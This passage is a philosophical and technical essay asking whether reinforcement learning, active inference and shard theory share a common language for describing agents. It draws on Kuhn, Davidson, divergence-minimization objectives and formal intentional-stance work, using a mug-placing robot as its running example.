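The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (not the Noé Kuhn of the paragliding example) claimed in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable. The term comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Two theories are incommensurable if they share no vocabulary in which we can state and compare all the claims of both.

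The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* illustrates this with the word "planet". Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. "Planets orbit the sun" is true for Copernicus but makes no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary, where the sun is itself a planet. They disagree about more than a single fact, because they sort the same bodies into different kinds.

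Thomas Kuhn later made the claim more precise. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he held that when two theories are incommensurable, nobody can define all the terms of one in the vocabulary of the other. A historian can't translate the old theory for modern readers, but can interpret it by teaching them how its terms worked. Kuhn came to liken learning those terms to becoming bilingual. He also insisted that scientists can still compare such theories.

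The word "reward" also means something different in each of the three frameworks. In reinforcement learning it is a measure of success, in active inference it is an observation like any other, and in shard theory it is an event that reshapes the network. So "the robot passed up reward" describes a failure in reinforcement learning, but not necessarily in the other two.

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, replied that we cannot make sense of a scheme that is wholly untranslatable. Points of view, a popular metaphor for conceptual schemes, can differ only if there is a common coordinate system on which to plot them, and that makes them less incomparable than they seemed. He noted that Thomas Kuhn himself explained pre-revolutionary science very well in post-revolutionary English.

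Davidson's main argument concerns how we could recognize such a scheme. To count some activity as speech, we have to credit the speakers with beliefs and intentions, and we can't do this in any detail without translating what they say. An alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable", and he thinks we don't understand truth in a language independently of translation. Failures of translation make sense only when most of the translation succeeds.

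In his example, a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are boats with two masts.) Your friend may have mistaken the boat, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you. We can treat an active inference theorist the same way. Suppose she says that the robot "believes" it will end up with the mug with probability 0.9. Since the robot plans with a separate, accurate forecast, it is better to conclude that she uses "believes" for what other people call wanting than that the robot is deluded.

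Davidson also imagines a minister who orders people to stop talking about emotions and intentions and to use physiological terms instead. For all the minister knows, people might use the new terms to mean what the old ones meant. The same doubt applies to replacing "desire" with "prior belief", and we can resolve it only by looking at how the agent uses the distribution.

Melogno (2020) notes that Thomas Kuhn distinguished interpretation from translation partly to answer Davidson. Someone who has learned two languages can recognize the second as a language even if some of its sentences have no equivalent in the first. This seems to me a fair reply to Davidson's general argument, but it matters less here.

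The same researchers write about all three frameworks in English, using the same probability theory, so the frameworks can be translated at least partly. The useful question is which claims a proposed common language leaves out or distorts.

### Is the Markov decision process neutral?

Most comparisons so far have used MDPs and POMDPs. Noé Kuhn adopts them as a "commensurable space" for economics and active inference, though he admits that this may be reductive. The choice is natural because both theories define their objectives in these models. But an MDP needs a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment and a fixed list of states, and neither requirement is neutral between the three theories.

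Take the boundary first. The robot that puts the mug away can press a button for the desk, worth 1, or use a random option that puts the mug on the left or right shelf, worth 0.9. Suppose that the chip that makes the random choice sits on the cable between the robot and the buttons. We can count the chip as part of the button panel or as part of the robot. This changes nothing physical, but at β = 1 the recursive form of active inference gives different answers:

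| The chip counts as part of | Expected reward of the random option | G of the random option | G of the desk | Reward maximizer chooses | Active inference chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 0.9 | −1.593 | −1 | Desk | Random shelf |
| The robot | 0.9 | −0.9 | −1 | Desk | Desk |

The recursive scheme gives credit for varied outcomes only when the randomness comes from outside the agent. Active inference defines the agent's boundary as a Markov blanket. In this case that doesn't settle whether the chip is inside the agent, because the cable on either side of the chip separates an inside from an outside equally well.

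The list of states matters just as much. The agent that swaps diamonds for dogs has a utility function only if the list includes the room, and whoever writes the MDP decides whether to include it before the comparison starts.

Shard theory fares worst because its main claims are about training, which an MDP of a trained robot doesn't include. Adding all the network's weights to the state would make the description complete, but it would not show which changes to the weights had created a shard.

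### One distance for every objective

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, propose a more general language. Friston is one of the co-authors. They divide everything into the agent's inputs, x, and its other variables, z, such as its actions and its internal representations. The agent then minimizes

D[p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)]

where p is the actual distribution of these variables and τ is a target. The target serves both as the agent's model of the world and as its preferences. Perception reduces the divergence by changing the representations, and action reduces it by changing the inputs.

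Different choices of z and τ produce many of the objectives that researchers already use:

| What z contains | What the agent gets credit for |
|---|---|
| Actions, if the target treats them as unrelated to the inputs | Unpredictable actions, as in maximum entropy reinforcement learning |
| Actions, if the target links them to the inputs | Influence over future inputs, known as empowerment |
| Hidden states | Information about the current situation |
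| Parameters of a world model | Information about how the world works |

This is a useful way to classify objectives, and Hafner and colleagues don't claim more than a conceptual result. But plain expected reward fits it awkwardly. A target proportional to exp(r(x)), where r is the reward, brings back the entropy bonus. To remove it, Hafner and colleagues multiply the target by the agent's own distribution, p(x):

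Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / (exp(r(x)) p(x))] = −E[r]

For the random shelf, the fixed target gives −1.593 and the modified one gives −0.9. The algebra works as long as we don't rescale the target so that its probabilities add up to 1, which the framework doesn't require. But the modified target changes whenever the agent changes its behaviour, so it is not a fixed standard that the agent tries to reach, and an economist would find it an odd way to represent a preference for a mug on the desk.

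Active inference does not fit perfectly either. According to Hafner and colleagues, it makes inputs as probable as possible under the model, whereas their agent matches a whole distribution. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) connects the two aims by showing that the joint divergence is an upper bound on the divergence between actual and preferred observations. With suitable definitions of p and τ, it also gives a lower bound on the objective of making preferred observations probable.

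Such bounds help in designing algorithms, but they need not preserve the ranking of plans. Suppose one plan has a divergence of 0.2 over observations and 1.0 over all the variables together, while a second plan has divergences of 0.7 and 0.8. The bound holds for both plans, but an agent that scores observations chooses the first and an agent that scores all the variables chooses the second.

The framework also assumes that the agent optimizes some objective, and shard theory doesn't supply one. We can always take the distribution that an agent produces as its target, which makes the divergence zero. Hafner and colleagues accept that this trivial description fits any system whose behaviour has stabilised. It is equivalent to a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does. They suggest that intelligent agents may use especially flexible world models as targets, which would be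 an informative restriction, but they leave this for others to test.

### When can we interpret a machine as an agent?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can predict a system in different ways. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do. We can treat a thermostat as wanting something if that is useful, without settling whether it really does.

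*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, 2022) gives a consistency test for interpreting a machine as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the state of the world is not directly observed. The machine changes its internal state in response to inputs, and an interpretation assigns each internal state a belief about the hidden state of the world. The interpretation is consistent if these beliefs change as Bayes' theorem requires and the machine always acts optimally given its belief and goal.

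The mug robot shows how an interpretation can fail. Suppose we interpret one of its internal states as even odds and another as a probability of 0.85 for the kitchen. The robot correctly enters the second state when its camera indicates the kitchen. Then it looks again, and the camera indicates the study. If the camera's errors are independent, the two readings cancel out and the probability should return to one half. If the robot stays in the 0.85 state, the interpretation fails the test for this POMDP. It could still pass for another POMDP in which a second look carries no information.

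McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignore a system's internal states and consider only its behaviour, meaning how it would respond to every sequence of inputs. They interpret the system as an agent by finding an imaginary environment, with a signal for success, in which this behaviour maximizes the probability of succeeding at least once. Every system has such an interpretation, and usually many. For any deterministic behaviour, there is even an environment in which only that behaviour is optimal, because any departure from it permanently rules out success. Behaviour alone therefore can't establish that a system is an agent.

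Their framework also shows how an agent's goal can distort the beliefs that an observer attributes to it. Suppose our robot wants to deliver at least one mug. Its first attempt succeeds 90% of the time, but it can't see the result. If the attempt succeeded, action A would deliver a second mug. If it failed, action B would deliver the first. The robot should choose B, which guarantees at least one delivery, while A leaves a 10% chance of none. An observer who sees it choose B could wrongly infer that it believes the first attempt failed.

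An observer might explain B by saying the robot wants to deliver a mug from now on and is certain its first move failed. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of updating "value-laden filtering", because the attributed belief assumes a failure that the robot has not observed. Another observer can attribute the accurate 10% and add that a second delivery doesn't count. Both accounts fit, so a difference in attributed beliefs can be offset by a difference in attributed goals over time as well as within a single choice.

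McGregor and colleagues accept every consistent belief state for a system, whereas they point out that work on the free energy principle tends to look for one privileged belief state. They also distinguish their theory from utility theory, but they still measure behaviour by a utility standard, because an agent that maximizes its probability of success is an expected utility maximizer with a utility of 1 for at least one success and 0 for none.

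McGregor and colleagues can't yet rank interpretations from better to worse, but they suspect that the answer lies in the limits on an agent's memory and computation. These limits also create a problem. In a classic puzzle, an absent-minded driver can't remember which junctions he has already passed, and his best policy is to choose at random. No interpretation of that policy has beliefs that update by value-laden filtering. The problem matters for shard theory, which is about agents that fall well short of ideal rationality.

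### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can't even establish whether something is an agent without making arbitrary choices. They start from a common definition with four conditions, and claim that each requires such a choice:

- **A boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Nan Jiang has shown that moving the boundary can change which policy is optimal for a reinforcement learning agent.
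- **Being the source of its actions.** Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes.
- **A goal.** We can describe a broken thermostat that always gives the same output as having the goal of giving that output. We need some further principle to dismiss this goal as meaningless.
- **Adaptation.** A robot that follows a fixed rule adapts if any response to a new input counts. It doesn't adapt if only a change in the rule counts.

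Together these choices make up a frame of reference, and Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and have not yet defined frames mathematically or proved the claim.

A good reply is to accept that agency depends on a frame but deny that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Speed depends on a frame too. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 has a speed of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Physicists don't regard this as a matter of taste, because they have a rule for converting one figure into the other. Some quantities, such as the difference between two passengers' speeds, are the same in both frames. Nobody has supplied a conversion rule for agency, but that is a gap in the theory, not evidence that the choice is arbitrary.

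Frames also differ in how well they predict the effects of interventions. Turning the dial from 20 degrees to 18 changes the output of a working thermostat but not of a broken one. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour does not determine reward "without intervention", and suggest predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame.

The reply is weaker for boundaries, because no measurement of the chip on the cable would show that the chip belongs to the robot. But we can still treat the boundary as part of the hypothesis. An active inference theorist who puts the chip in the environment predicts that the mug will go to a random shelf, and one who puts it in the robot predicts that the mug will go to the desk. At least one of these predictions will be wrong.

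### Working without a neutral language

Some researchers think that expected utility is already the common language. It can describe the agent with the diamond and the dog if outcomes may include the room, the one that looks at covered coins if they may include the agent's knowledge, and the one that prefers a random shelf if they may include the odds of a lottery. But the theory predicts less with each addition. For example, once outcomes include the odds, Independence no longer rules out preferring a random shelf.

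A more modest argument for expected utility is that an agent that maximizes it has no obvious reason to rewrite itself. In an online exchange, a defender of active inference replied that active inference agents are stable by construction, because they seek to remain themselves, however they redefine themselves. This seems too weak a standard for stability, because an agent that rewrote itself to want only diamonds, and then sought to remain that way, would count as stable even though it had stopped wanting dogs.

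Roman Leventov, who co-wrote *Predictive Minds*, favours using several theories of cognition and value together. The argument for this is that any model simple enough to compute with leaves something out, and different models leave out different things. Someone who considers only utilities may not check whether an agent will give up something to get useless information, and someone who considers only free energy may not ask what the agent's training rewarded. When the theories predict different actions, someone using several of them needs to know which has worked best for which kind of agent, and experiments so far provide very little evidence on this.

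Another defender of the free energy principle proposed choosing a theory according to what we already know. If we know the reward function and how the world works, we would use reinforcement learning. If we have only records of what an agent observed and did, we would start from how often each observation and action occurred and infer the agent's beliefs and rewards. This is sensible advice, but the records determine a unique reward function only if we assume that the agent reasons optimally, and the same person described the human brain as "massively suboptimal".

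Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models the brain as a reinforcement learning system, doubts that free-energy language adds anything. If its supporters ever produced a definition of an agent that matched common sense, he would first try to restate it without free energy. He would see a good reason to use their language only if this proved impossible or pointlessly convoluted. That test is fair, and much of active inference would fail it, since we can write its curiosity as a reward for knowledge. Its preference for varied outcomes comes closer to passing, because no fixed reward function reproduces it when the agent can randomize. But this preference is a feature of one planning objective and doesn't define an agent.

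Byrnes also argues that someone who understood a robot's algorithm well enough could predict everything it would do without deciding what it "believes" or whether it is an agent. A description of the algorithm favours none of the three frameworks, because it need not contain any term for a goal. For a robot with a few lines of code, such a description may be all we need. Nobody yet understands the algorithm of a large neural network this well, so researchers still need some theory of what the network is trying to do.
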